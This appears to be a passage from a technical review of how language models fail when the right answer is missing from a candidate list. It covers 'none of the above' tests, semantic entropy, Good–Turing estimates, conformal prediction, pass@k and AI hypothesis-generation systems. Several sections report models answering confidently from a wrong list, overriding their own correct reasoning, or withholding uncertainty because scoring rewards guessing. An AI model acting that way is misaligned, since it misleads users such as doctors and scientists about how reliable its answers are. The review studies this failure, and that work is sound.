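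Munot then added a "none of the above" option. The models selected it in 93% to 100% of lists when the wrong choices came at random from elsewhere in the dataset, and in 79% to 88% when the wrong choices were the passages that originally accompanied the question. On the legal cases, Jev selected it in 37% of lists, Luna Decisions in 17% and d1 in 7%.

The legal cases may be difficult partly because concluding that a case violates no article requires judging every article on the list. In addition, 847 of the 1,000 cases in the dataset involve a violation, so "none" would often look unlikely even to a careful reader. Still, a test with random wrong options makes rejection look much easier than it is likely to be in practice, where the wrong options are usually relevant to the question.

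Decision models may have more information about their own uncertainty than they return. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev on questions with known probabilities. Its answers looked as if it had given some probability to a third response besides true and false, "I don't know", and left it out. Estimating that probability and correcting for it raised a measure of agreement with the true probabilities from a median of 0.771 to 0.978. The evidence is indirect, since Jev never returns this probability. "I don't know" may also mean that Jev is unsure which option is right, not that it believes none is.

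### When nobody mentions the possibility

The opening diagnosis system had no "none of the above" option, and nobody had asked it to consider whether its list was complete. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, tested this situation with questions about videos. On one set of first-person videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that the right answer was missing 60.6% of the time when "none of the above" was an option and 52.6% of the time when the instructions allowed it to reject the list. With the usual instruction to choose an answer, it did so 1.4% of the time. Other models were also at or near zero. (A model that picks an option in the last case is doing what it was told, so this shows how little a user learns without asking, not what the model could recognise if asked.)

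Giving models more frames from each video improved their accuracy on ordinary questions but made them less likely to notice when the right answer wasn't listed. Repeating one frame had almost no effect on a Gemma model, so the extra content seems to matter more than the longer input. Extra details can also support a wrong option, and Wang and colleagues suggest that richer evidence helps a model match the video to an option without helping it judge whether any option is right.

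Asking models to check each option step by step worked better. With a "none of the above" option, Qwen3-VL detected 48.2% of missing answers, up from 17.4%. However, replies became much longer, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.9%.

In medicine, *When Confidence Fails* found that the more accurate of two models was worse at rejecting a list with no right answer. With the right answer present, GPT-5 answered 82.8% of 500 questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 78.4%. With the right answer removed, GPT-5 abstained on 19.2% and GPT-4o on 38.2%. However, GPT-5's average stated confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 18.6% of the questions, against 42.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 might therefore be safer for a doctor who reads the confidence as well as the answer.

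The abstention rates in this study are hard to interpret because models abstained by choosing the "insufficient information" option. A question can contain all the information needed even if the answer isn't listed, so a model that knew the answer would have good reason to think this option was wrong too. Tam and colleagues found that wording affects accuracy even when the meaning is nearly the same. GPT-4o mini was right 37.6% of the time when the correct option was "Answer not found" and 49.4% of the time when it was a statement that none of the options was correct.

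### Why models choose a wrong option

One explanation is that models have learned from tests in which a listed answer is always right. GPT-5 mini's reply to the question about groups of people fits this explanation well. It correctly worked out that the answer was 3, but then concluded that, given the choices, "the intended answer must be 6".

Tam and colleagues' training experiment offers some support. They trained Llama 3 8B on questions where "none of the above" was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none" was right, and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Part of the improvement therefore came from choosing "none" more often, but average accuracy across the two kinds of question still rose by about 10 points. Training can evidently change the habit, though that doesn't prove that earlier training created it.

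Another explanation is that scoring rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. They propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

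This could explain much of what happens when models don't know the answer, as with many of the Arctic questions. It explains less about Kim and Jung's results, which cover questions the models had reliably solved, because a model that has calculated 1.58198 doesn't need to guess. The small effect of changing the penalty doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, because their argument is about the scores that shape a model during development, and a habit learned then could persist under a different scoring rule in the prompt.

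A third explanation is that models choose the least wrong option instead of recognising a right one. Eltahir and colleagues tested this by combining the options for several questions, including all the right answers, into one list and asking the model to match each question to its answer. A model that recognises the right answers should do as well as before, but one that eliminates the worst of four options should do worse, because the list now includes options that suit the other questions. On the passage questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 95.5% to 92.3%, while the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. When the wrong options came from unrelated passages instead, every text model did at least as well as on ordinary multiple choice, so the length of the list didn't cause the drop.

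Choosing the least wrong option is a form of comparative acceptance, which works well as long as one option is right. Training and scoring could both teach a model to rely on comparison, so the explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Better scoring should help most when a model is unsure, while practice with lists that contain no right answer should also help when the model has worked out the answer and doesn't find it among the options.

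### Rejecting a list and writing one

In all these experiments, someone else supplied the list, so they test whether a model can reject bad options, not whether it can generate good ones. Kim and Jung's models could usually work out the missing answer and compare it with the list. But a model that leaves an answer off its own list may not have thought of it. Its reasoning would then contain no answer like 1.58198 to conflict with the options, and it would have to notice that each option fits the evidence poorly.

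A supplied list also has a disadvantage, because an exam question implies that one of its options is right. A list the model wrote itself doesn't imply this, so the model might doubt it more readily. GPT-5's 10.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often it would accept a wrong answer from its own incomplete list. That rate could be higher or lower.

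## Confidence computed from a model's own sampled answers

A system can also build its own candidate list by asking a language model the same question several times and collecting the different answers. Many methods then compute confidence from how well the sampled answers agree. These methods are popular because they need no labelled data, and some need only the text of the answers.

Take again the patient whose notes describe an underactive thyroid. Suppose a model diagnoses this patient ten times and answers depression six times, anaemia twice, and sleep apnoea and burnout once each. The right diagnosis is missing from all ten samples.

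### Counting votes

Self-consistency treats the samples as votes:

1. Ask the model to reason through the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the attempts can differ.
2. Keep only the final answer from each attempt.
3. Return the most common answer, and use its share of the votes as the confidence.

Depression gets the highest confidence here, 0.60. The method assumes that correct attempts should agree while wrong ones should disagree, because there are many ways to go wrong. This assumption fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. The vote shares also add up to one over the sampled answers, so thyroid disease, which was not sampled, gets zero confidence.

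### Semantic entropy

Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers. With text, somebody has to decide whether "depression" and "major depressive disorder" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, handles this with a second model that judges whether one statement implies another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, divides by the total so that the groups sum to one, and computes

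$$SE=-\sum_{c} p'(c)\,\log_2 p'(c)$$

where $p'(c)$ is the resulting probability of group $c$. If the model's probabilities are not available, vote shares can replace them. The ten diagnoses above then have an entropy of 1.57 bits. Ten identical answers would have an entropy of 0 and ten different ones 3.32, and a high value is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

Dividing each sampled answer's probability by the total for all sampled answers amounts to assuming that the correct answer was sampled. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a question about whose coronation William Walton wrote a march for. In one scenario, the sampled answers meaning George VI have a total probability of 0.5, and "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii" have 0.1 each, which leaves 0.2 for unsampled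 answers. In the other, every sampled probability is half as large, which leaves 0.6. After the division, both scenarios have the same four probabilities, 0.625 and three of 0.125, and the same entropy of 1.55 bits.

Their remedy keeps the leftover probability and spreads it evenly over the possible meanings, including "other answers". The entropy becomes 1.83 bits in the first scenario and 2.20 in the second, so the measure now reflects what is missing. In tests with short answers, it predicted errors better than seven other methods. But "other answers" receives only one share, 0.12 of the 0.6 in the second scenario, however many other answers there are. The even split is also a convention, since some of the leftover probability belongs to new wordings of answers already on the list.

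Agreement can also mislead in the opposite direction, by being low when all the answers are right. If someone asks for an animal that lives in the desert, ten samples might name ten different animals and all be right. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. Measures based only on agreement did poorly when several answers were right, because they could not separate varied right answers from varied wrong ones. On the vague questions, the three models they tested mostly picked one interpretation and answered it without asking for clarification. No type of measure was always best, although agreement often did best when the researchers mixed all three kinds of question.

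### A multiple-choice question made from samples

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, use the samples to question the model a second time. Their method, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), works like this:

1. The model gives the answer it considers most probable, which is the one to be assessed.
2. It answers the question a few more times with some randomness.
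3. A second model groups answers with compatible meanings, and each group becomes one option in a multiple-choice question.
4. The researchers add "None of the above" as a last option.
5. The original model reads this question, and the probability it gives to the letter of the first answer is the confidence.

Without the grouping in step 3, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers and split the probability between them. The last step uses the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

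Seeing alternative answers appears to help a model judge its own answer. With eight extra samples, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was between 0.924 and 0.940 for seven open models. With two extra samples, it was at least 0.915. When the researchers asked whether the first answer was true without providing extra samples, AUROC fell to between 0.737 and 0.890.

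For the thyroid patient, the options would be depression, anaemia, sleep apnoea, burnout and "None of the above", which would be the only right answer. Language models did badly in this situation when researchers removed the correct answers from exams. An overall AUROC doesn't show how well the method works in such cases, because it combines questions where the model sampled the correct answer with questions where it didn't.

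An older experiment suggests that adding a "None of the above" option helps. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 sample four answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, then choose among them. The probability of the chosen letter barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53. When they added "None of the above" and used its probability as a measure of doubt, AUROC rose to 0.73. Asking PaLM 2 whether a single answer was correct, without showing it the others, did about as well at 0.74. This yes-or-no method is simpler, but with GPT-3 its AUROC was only 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

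### Separate judgements that add up to 300%

Judging each answer separately could help with the missing-option problem, because the confidences don't have to add up to 100%. If a model gave the four diagnoses 15%, 5%, 5% and 5%, the remaining 70% would indicate that the correct diagnosis was probably not among them.

A model's confidences in competing answers can add up to more than 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models exam questions with four options and asked how confident they were in each option, one at a time. Exactly one option was right, so the four confidences should have totalled 100%. When each option was presented as the model's own answer, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence. When the same options were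 presented as a user's answers, it was between about 135% and 243%.

The researchers had placed each of the four answers in the model's part of the conversation, so the model hadn't chosen them. The results therefore show the effect of attributing an answer to the model, not the effect of the model working one out. A similar gap also appeared on questions without listed options, and in a smaller test of GPT-5.2, where presenting an answer as the model's own raised its confidence by 8 to 22 percentage points.

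Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as if a user had written it before asking for a confidence. This takes little extra compute and improves calibration, but confidences that total 135% or more still leave no remainder for a missing option. Dividing each confidence by the total would make them sum to 100%, but would reintroduce the assumption that one of the listed answers is right.

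### Estimating what has not appeared

Statisticians can directly estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all answers that have not yet appeared in a sample. It equals the chance that the next sampled answer will be new. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953, based on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

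Let $p_y$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ on any one draw. The chance that $y$ has not appeared after $n$ independent draws is $(1-p_y)^n$, so the expected missing mass is

$$M_n=\sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^n$$

Nobody can calculate this directly, because it depends on answers that nobody has seen. But consider $N_1$, the number of answers that appear exactly once. An answer can make its single appearance on any of the $n$ draws and must be absent from the other $n-1$, so

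$$\frac{E[N_1]}{n}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_y n\,p_y(1-p_y)^{n-1}=\sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^{n-1}=M_{n-1}$$

On average, the fraction of samples whose answer appears only once therefore equals the missing mass with one fewer sample. This makes intuitive sense because, if we set aside one of the ten samples, its answer is new to the other nine exactly when it appeared only once. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, uses the same identity.

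In the thyroid example, sleep apnoea and burnout each appeared once, so the estimated chance that the next sample is a diagnosis the model hasn't given yet is 2/10, or 20%.

Now suppose the model had answered "depression" all ten times. No answer appears exactly once, so the estimate is 0/10 = 0, even though the list is just as wrong as before. Zero is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the model's next answer will be new, because it would probably answer "depression" again. But no amount of repetition shows that the model can give the correct answer. If it never answers "underactive thyroid" to these notes, the true missing mass can be zero while the right option is missing.

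The 0.2 in the first case is no better as an estimate of the chance that the correct diagnosis is missing, because the unseen 20% could all be other wrong diagnoses. In the desert example, ten different animals would give an estimate of 1, even though all ten are right.

Ten samples are also too few for a precise estimate. A model that gave some other answer 26% of the time would still produce ten identical answers in about 5% of cases. Kalai and colleagues quote a general guarantee that the estimate is within

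$$\frac{1}{N}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

of the true missing mass with probability at least $1-\gamma$, where $N$ is the number of samples. At 95% probability, this margin is 1.70 for ten samples, which is useless for a quantity that can't exceed 1. For 1,000 samples it is 0.16.

This estimate also depends on how answers are grouped. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses it to measure how much of a model's possible output its samples have not reached, and notes that counting paraphrases as separate answers makes the estimate too high. If one of the six samples that answered depression were worded differently and the system counted it as a separate answer, the estimate for the patient would rise from 0.2 to 0.3.

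### Conformal prediction and "everything else"

To learn how often the truth is missing, someone has to compare a model's lists with known answers. Conformal prediction does this systematically. It returns a set of answers in place of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the truth with a chosen probability, say 90%. (Researchers have also used it to decide when a robot should ask for help.) The standard method has four steps:

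1. Collect some questions with known answers.
2. For each one, calculate a score that is high when the right answer looks unlikely to the model, such as one minus the answer's probability.
3. Set a threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed.
4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 known questions, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor.

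The method works well for an image classifier, which can score every class. A language model has too many possible answers to score them all, so the set can contain only answers that the model has sampled. If the correct answer is missing from the samples on 40% of questions, no threshold can put it in 90% of the sets.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) solves this by adding an "everything else" label that stands for all answers outside the samples. A prediction set that includes this label covers any correct answer the model failed to sample. Including it every time would satisfy the guarantee but give the user no information, so the method aims to include it as rarely as possible.

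Their method first decides how many samples each question should get. It keeps sampling while one more answer would noticeably reduce the missing mass, which changes by

$$M_{t+1}-M_t=-\sum_y p_y^2(1-p_y)^t\approx-\frac{2N_2}{t^2}$$

after $t$ samples. $N_2$ is the number of answers seen exactly twice, and the approximation comes from the same kind of counting as before. In the thyroid example only anaemia appeared twice, so an eleventh sample should reduce the missing mass by about 2/100 = 0.02. The method stops when the expected reduction falls below a cut-off, which the researchers choose so that the average number of samples stays within a budget. (The paper's algorithm prints the inequality for stopping in a direction that conflicts with its own theorem.) After a single sample the estimated reduction is always zero, so the rule needs a few samples before it means anything. Noorani and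 colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are difficult to make from very few samples.

The method then gives each option a score:

$$S(y)=\begin{cases}1-\hat p(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is a sampled answer}\\[2pt] 2-\hat M & \text{if } y \text{ is ``everything else''}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat p(y)$ is the estimated probability of a sampled answer and $\hat M$ is the estimated missing mass. For the thyroid patient, $\hat M$ is 0.2. Scaling the vote shares to sum to the remaining 0.8 gives depression 0.48, anaemia 0.16, and sleep apnoea and burnout 0.08 each. Their scores are 0.52, 0.84, 0.92 and 0.92, and "everything else" scores 1.80. A threshold of 0.90 would return depression and anaemia, and a threshold of 1.85 would return all four diagnoses and "everything else". As the threshold rises, "everything else" is always the last to enter the set, because it scores at least 1 and sampled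 answers score at most 1.

The threshold comes from questions with known answers, as in ordinary conformal prediction. If the model sampled the right answer to such a question, the question contributes that answer's score. Otherwise it contributes the score of "everything else". The ranking argument above proves the guarantee, and it doesn't require the model's answers to resemble the truth.

Noorani and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, Conformal Language Modeling and SCOPE-Gen, after adding the label to both and matching the average number of samples. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a target of 95%, the label appeared in about 16% of the new method's sets, compared with 70% and 61% for the earlier methods. At least 79% of the new method's sets therefore contained the right answer itself. The earlier methods were not designed to use such a label,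 so the comparison somewhat favours the new one.

How often the label is needed depends heavily on the target. On the same problems, the new method never needed it at a target of 90% but needed it in 48% of sets at 97%. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT models, GPT-4o needed it in 40% of sets to reach a target of only 80%.

### Right on average

Statisticians call the share of sets that contain the truth "coverage". A set that includes "everything else" counts as containing the truth when the truth isn't on its candidate list, so 95% coverage doesn't mean that the truth is on 95% of the candidate lists.

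The guarantee is also an average over questions. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with known diagnoses, and the model's samples lack the right one for 400 of them. To reach 90% coverage, the threshold must be high enough for the label to cover about 300 of the 400. The remaining 100 are the patients with the lowest estimated missing mass, because a low estimate gives the label a high score. For these patients, the model kept repeating the same few wrong diagnoses.

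Ten identical answers give the label a score of 2, the highest possible. If more than 100 of the 400 patients had a score of 2, the threshold would rise to 2 and every set would include "everything else". If fewer did, none of those patients' sets would include it. So the method can reach its 90% target and still fail whenever the model is consistently wrong, which is when a doctor most needs a warning.

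Labelled data restore coverage for the hospital's patients as a whole, but not for any one patient or disease. The hospital could check coverage separately for patients with thyroid disease, but only if it thought to consider that disease. The guarantee also no longer holds if new patients differ from those used to set the threshold. Labelled data are still valuable because the hospital could not tell from agreement between samples alone that 40% of the lists lack the right answer.

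### Do more samples help?

When the right answers are known, researchers can measure how coverage of the list grows with the number of samples. They call the result pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is right. If a single sample is right with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Given $n$ samples of which $c$ are right, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

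The fraction is the share of all selections of $k$ samples that contain no right answer. With two right answers among ten samples, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, pass@k depends on which answers are right, so nobody can calculate it for a question that is still open.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, measured pass@k on olympiad-level mathematics for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model: the base model, the model after reinforcement learning, and a version trained with a safeguard described below. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

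| Samples | Base model | After reinforcement learning | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

Here, every fourfold increase in samples raised the base model's coverage by 11 to 19 percentage points, whereas going from 8 to 16 patches in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' coding experiment added almost nothing. But a method is still needed to pick the right answer out of 256, and majority voting often fails to do so.

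### Does reinforcement learning narrow the list?

The table also bears on a dispute about how reinforcement learning affects the range of answers a model can reach. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that this range often narrows during training. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, so training had made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's output, could add new answers.

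In Zhou's explanation, training typically uses a small group of attempts at each problem, eight in his experiment. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no success and give the model nothing to learn from. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's answers less varied, and the model may stop producing the rare right answer before training can reinforce it. Zhou's safeguard keeps the model close to its original behaviour on any problem that the base model failed in all eight attempts.

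Zhou's results support the narrowing less firmly than his explanation suggests. At 256 samples, the trained model was only 0.8 points behind the base model, and separate training runs varied by about as much. On an easier set of problems, the trained model was one point ahead. He reports a much larger loss, 39 points, on problems that the base model solved rarely but not extremely rarely. However, his counts are inconsistent, since he lists an average of 654 lost problems in this group but only about 201 across all groups. The gain from the safeguard, 4.7 points at 256 samples, is more convincing because it appeared in all three training runs.

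*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can carry a model beyond its base when training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. The two positions may be compatible. If a model learns nothing from hard problems because it never solves them, practice on easier ones could raise its success rate until it solves some hard ones and can learn from them. Zhou himself names curricula, along with search and tools, as ways to reach new answers. The dispute therefore seems to be about particular ways of training. Experiments on a model as small as Zhou's also can't show how the largest current models behave.

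Narrowing would affect confidence as well as coverage. On problems that the base model rarely solved, Zhou's trained model kept only 19% of the original answer variety. If training removes rare right answers and makes the remaining wrong ones more alike, the top answer's vote share rises, and semantic entropy and the Good–Turing estimate fall. All three measures would then indicate greater certainty on questions where the model had become less likely to produce the right answer.

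## Missing hypotheses in scientific and diagnostic AI

Scientists now ask language models to propose explanations and treatments that nobody has tested. These questions have no known answers to check against, so scientists can't tell from the output whether the best hypothesis is missing. Human scientists also have this problem with unconceived alternatives, but an AI system can write and rank hundreds of hypotheses in a few days, and a long ranked list is easy to mistake for a complete one.

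### How Co-Scientist and Robin build their lists

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system made of several agents. All of them run on the Gemini model but have different instructions. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and the agents then work in a loop:

1. The Generation agent searches the web for papers, simulates debates between experts and writes the first hypotheses.
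2. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, novelty and safety, and filters out flawed ones.
3. The Ranking agent runs a tournament in which it compares two hypotheses at a time. The leading ones get a longer simulated debate.
4. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining or simplifying the leaders, or by deliberately moving away from them. The new ones join the tournament and the old ones stay in it.
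5. The Meta-review agent summarises the recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

Scientists can also enter hypotheses of their own, and at the end they get a ranked list from which to choose experiments.

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, holds two tournaments in a row. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, applied it to dry macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin read 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the proposals in pairs, and the winner was to help certain cells in the eye engulf debris. Robin then proposed 30 existing drugs that might do this and ranked them in the same way. The researchers tested the top five, gave Robin the data, and tested ten more drugs in a second round. The best was ripasudil, which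 doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. (Robin's analysis found a 7.5-fold increase in engulfing, whereas a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase.)

The second round shows that a laboratory result can change which drugs are on the list, as well as their order. But once Robin had used the first tournament to choose engulfing debris as the mechanism to target, a drug that works through one of the other nine mechanisms was unlikely to be among the 30, however good it was.

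### What a tournament rating measures

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses by Elo rating, a method from chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points, gains points when it wins a comparison and loses them when it loses. In the standard version, the predicted chance that A beats B is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. If both ratings were 300 points lower, the prediction would be the same, because the formula, like softmax, uses only the difference. The winner of a standard match also gains exactly what the loser gives up. The average rating therefore stays at 1,200 whether the hypotheses are brilliant or hopeless, and a better hypothesis that never entered has no effect on any rating.

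*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) makes the related criticism that Co-Scientist's tournament has no likelihood, so it can't detect when a result is improbable under a hypothesis, as 80 heads in 100 tosses would be for a fair coin. The Reflection agent looks for conflicts with published findings, though, which is a rough substitute.

Gottweis and colleagues found that the highest ratings Co-Scientist gave its own hypotheses kept rising as it worked longer on 203 research goals, which shows that later hypotheses tended to beat earlier ones by those ratings. On 11 goals, experts ranked its output against that of three other models and preferred Co-Scientist overall, but only narrowly. Its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and the average across all four systems, without ties, is 2.5. The paper calls this evaluation small-scale.

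Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) doubt that adding agents helps much with coverage. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, they argue that critique and re-ranking only reorder samples that the underlying model has already produced. This is true of the Ranking agent but too strong for the Evolution agent, which adds new hypotheses and can read more papers while writing them. Still, the same model writes the new hypotheses, and most of the Evolution agent's methods start from the current top-ranked ones. If those all share a false assumption, the new hypotheses may well share it too.

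### HypoSpace

Measuring how many good hypotheses a model misses requires a complete list of them, which no open scientific problem has. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, therefore built three artificial tasks in which a program can write out every hypothesis that fits the observations:

- **Causal graphs.** The model sees which parts of a network respond when an experimenter disturbs one part, and proposes a diagram of causes. Suppose disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes C, and disturbing C changes nothing. A may affect C only through B, or it may also affect C directly, so two diagrams fit.
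- **Block structures.** The model sees a grid of blocks from above and proposes how high each stack is. If three squares are occupied and a stack can have one, two or three blocks, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 structures fit.
- **Genetic rules.** The model sees whether offspring have a trait, given which parents have it, and proposes a logical rule built from operators such as "and", "or" and "not".

A model usually makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations, and uniqueness is the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal. Recovery is the share of valid hypotheses that the model finds. Suppose there are ten valid hypotheses and the model makes ten proposals. Eight fit the observations, but three of those eight are repeats. The other two proposals are new but wrong. Validity is then 80%, uniqueness 70% and recovery 50%.

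The table gives recovery in per cent at the three levels of difficulty, from easiest to hardest.

| Model | Causal graphs | Block structures | Genetic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 / 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 99 | 100 / 72 / 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 95 | 100 / 72 / 47 |
| Grok 4 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 89 / 51 / 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98 / 93 / 80 | 96 / 99 / 85 | 83 / 54 / 36 |
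| Claude Opus 4 | 78 / 65 / 51 | 100 / 78 / 49 | 70 / 48 / 24 |
| GPT-4o | 61 / 38 / 7 | 59 / 31 / 14 | 38 / 27 / 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24 / 18 / 2 | 19 / 9 / 6 | 29 / 15 / 11 |

The best models had almost no trouble with the first two tasks until Chen, Lin and colleagues made the tasks larger. With 160 valid causal graphs, every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini and Grok still fitted the observations, but the models found only 71%, 72% and 58% of the valid graphs, respectively. With 125 valid block structures, they found 75%, 65% and 79%. A user who checked each proposal would have found no mistakes, even though 21% to 42% of the valid hypotheses were missing.

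A model with a higher share of valid proposals can still find fewer of the valid hypotheses. On the hardest genetic rules, 68% of GPT-4o's proposals were valid, compared with 65% of GPT-5's, but GPT-5 found more than three times as many of the valid rules.

The genetic task probably exaggerates the problem, though. The scoring program treats "x and y" and "y and x" as one rule, but it merges only simple variants like these. It appears to count "x" and "x and (x or y)" as two hypotheses, even though they always give the same result. A scientist who had thought of "x" would lose little by missing the longer version.

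Recovery equals coverage if every valid hypothesis is equally likely to be true, but otherwise the two can differ. The models were strongly biased toward simple rules, and in one comparison none of the seven found a valid rule with more than three operators. Coverage is therefore higher than recovery if true rules also tend to be simple, but if they don't, the models will consistently miss the complex ones.

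Telling models how complex each proposal should be helped some of them. Grok 4 went from recovering none of the complex rules to recovering 17%, and overall recovery rose for four models but fell for the other three, including GPT-5. The method also allocated proposals to each level of complexity according to how many valid rules existed at that level, which nobody would know in a real investigation.

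### How few hypotheses repeated sampling can find

Chen, Lin and colleagues explain low recovery with a short piece of mathematics. Suppose that $M$ hypotheses are valid, that the model proposes hypothesis $h$ with probability $p(h)$, and that it makes $N$ independent proposals. The chance that $h$ appears at least once is $1-(1-p(h))^N$, so the expected number of different hypotheses is

$$E[C_N]=\sum_h \left(1-(1-p(h))^N\right)$$

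Now separate the model's $K$ favourites, which have a total probability of $\alpha$, from the rest. Each favourite adds at most 1 to the sum, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Each of the others adds at most $N p(h)$, because the chance of appearing at least once cannot exceed the expected number of appearances. The probabilities of the others total $1-\alpha$, and so

$$E[C_N]\le K+N(1-\alpha)$$

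If there are 100 valid hypotheses and the model puts 99% of its probability on five of them, 100 samples will yield at most 5 + 100 × 0.01 = 6 different hypotheses on average, and 1,000 samples will yield at most 15. At 10,000 samples the bound is 105, which is no longer useful because there are only 100 hypotheses, but the exact average can still be calculated. If the other 95 hypotheses share the last 1% equally, the model will have found about 67 of the 100.

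After 100 samples, the missing mass (the chance that the next proposal will be new) is only about 1%, although about 94 valid hypotheses have yet to appear.

The bound assumes independent proposals, but the benchmark's proposals can't have been independent. With 160 independent draws, a model does best by giving all 160 causal graphs the same probability, and even then it would find only about 63% of them on average. GPT-5 found 71%. The paper calls its samples independent, but its task descriptions also include a history of the model's earlier proposals, which would explain how GPT-5 beat the limit. The results are therefore weak evidence for the bound. More troublingly, they suggest that strong models repeat themselves even when they can see what they have already proposed.

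Drawing more samples didn't reliably help either. With three times as many proposals on the hardest genetic rules, recovery changed by −1.4 points for GPT-4o, +1.8 for Claude Opus 4 and −9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra proposals can't remove a hypothesis the model has already found, so Gemini's fall must come from differences between runs.

One test used real data on which combinations of deletions among six yeast genes killed the cell. The researchers listed every logical rule consistent with the data. GPT-5 and Grok 4 found all of them, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 found 86%, and the other three models found none. The best models therefore do well when the list is short, and the difficulty comes more from the number of possibilities than from the biology.

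### Predictions that nothing will happen

A model can also produce many hypotheses but miss one kind. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the research questions from recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and had them propose hypotheses without seeing the authors' own. They then asked the preprint authors to rate the models' hypotheses and received usable ratings from 5,259 scientists.

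The models rarely predicted that an expected effect would be absent. One paper, for example, predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not change their hostility towards the other party, because that hostility comes from stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce hostility. The reasoning model o3 predicted that such content would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

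Authors predicted that an effect was absent in 0.8% of papers, and almost every model did so in less than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors made such a prediction, none of the 26 models did. In the other 9.4%, at least one model predicted that some effect was absent, but not necessarily the same effect, so the models may have matched the authors even less often.

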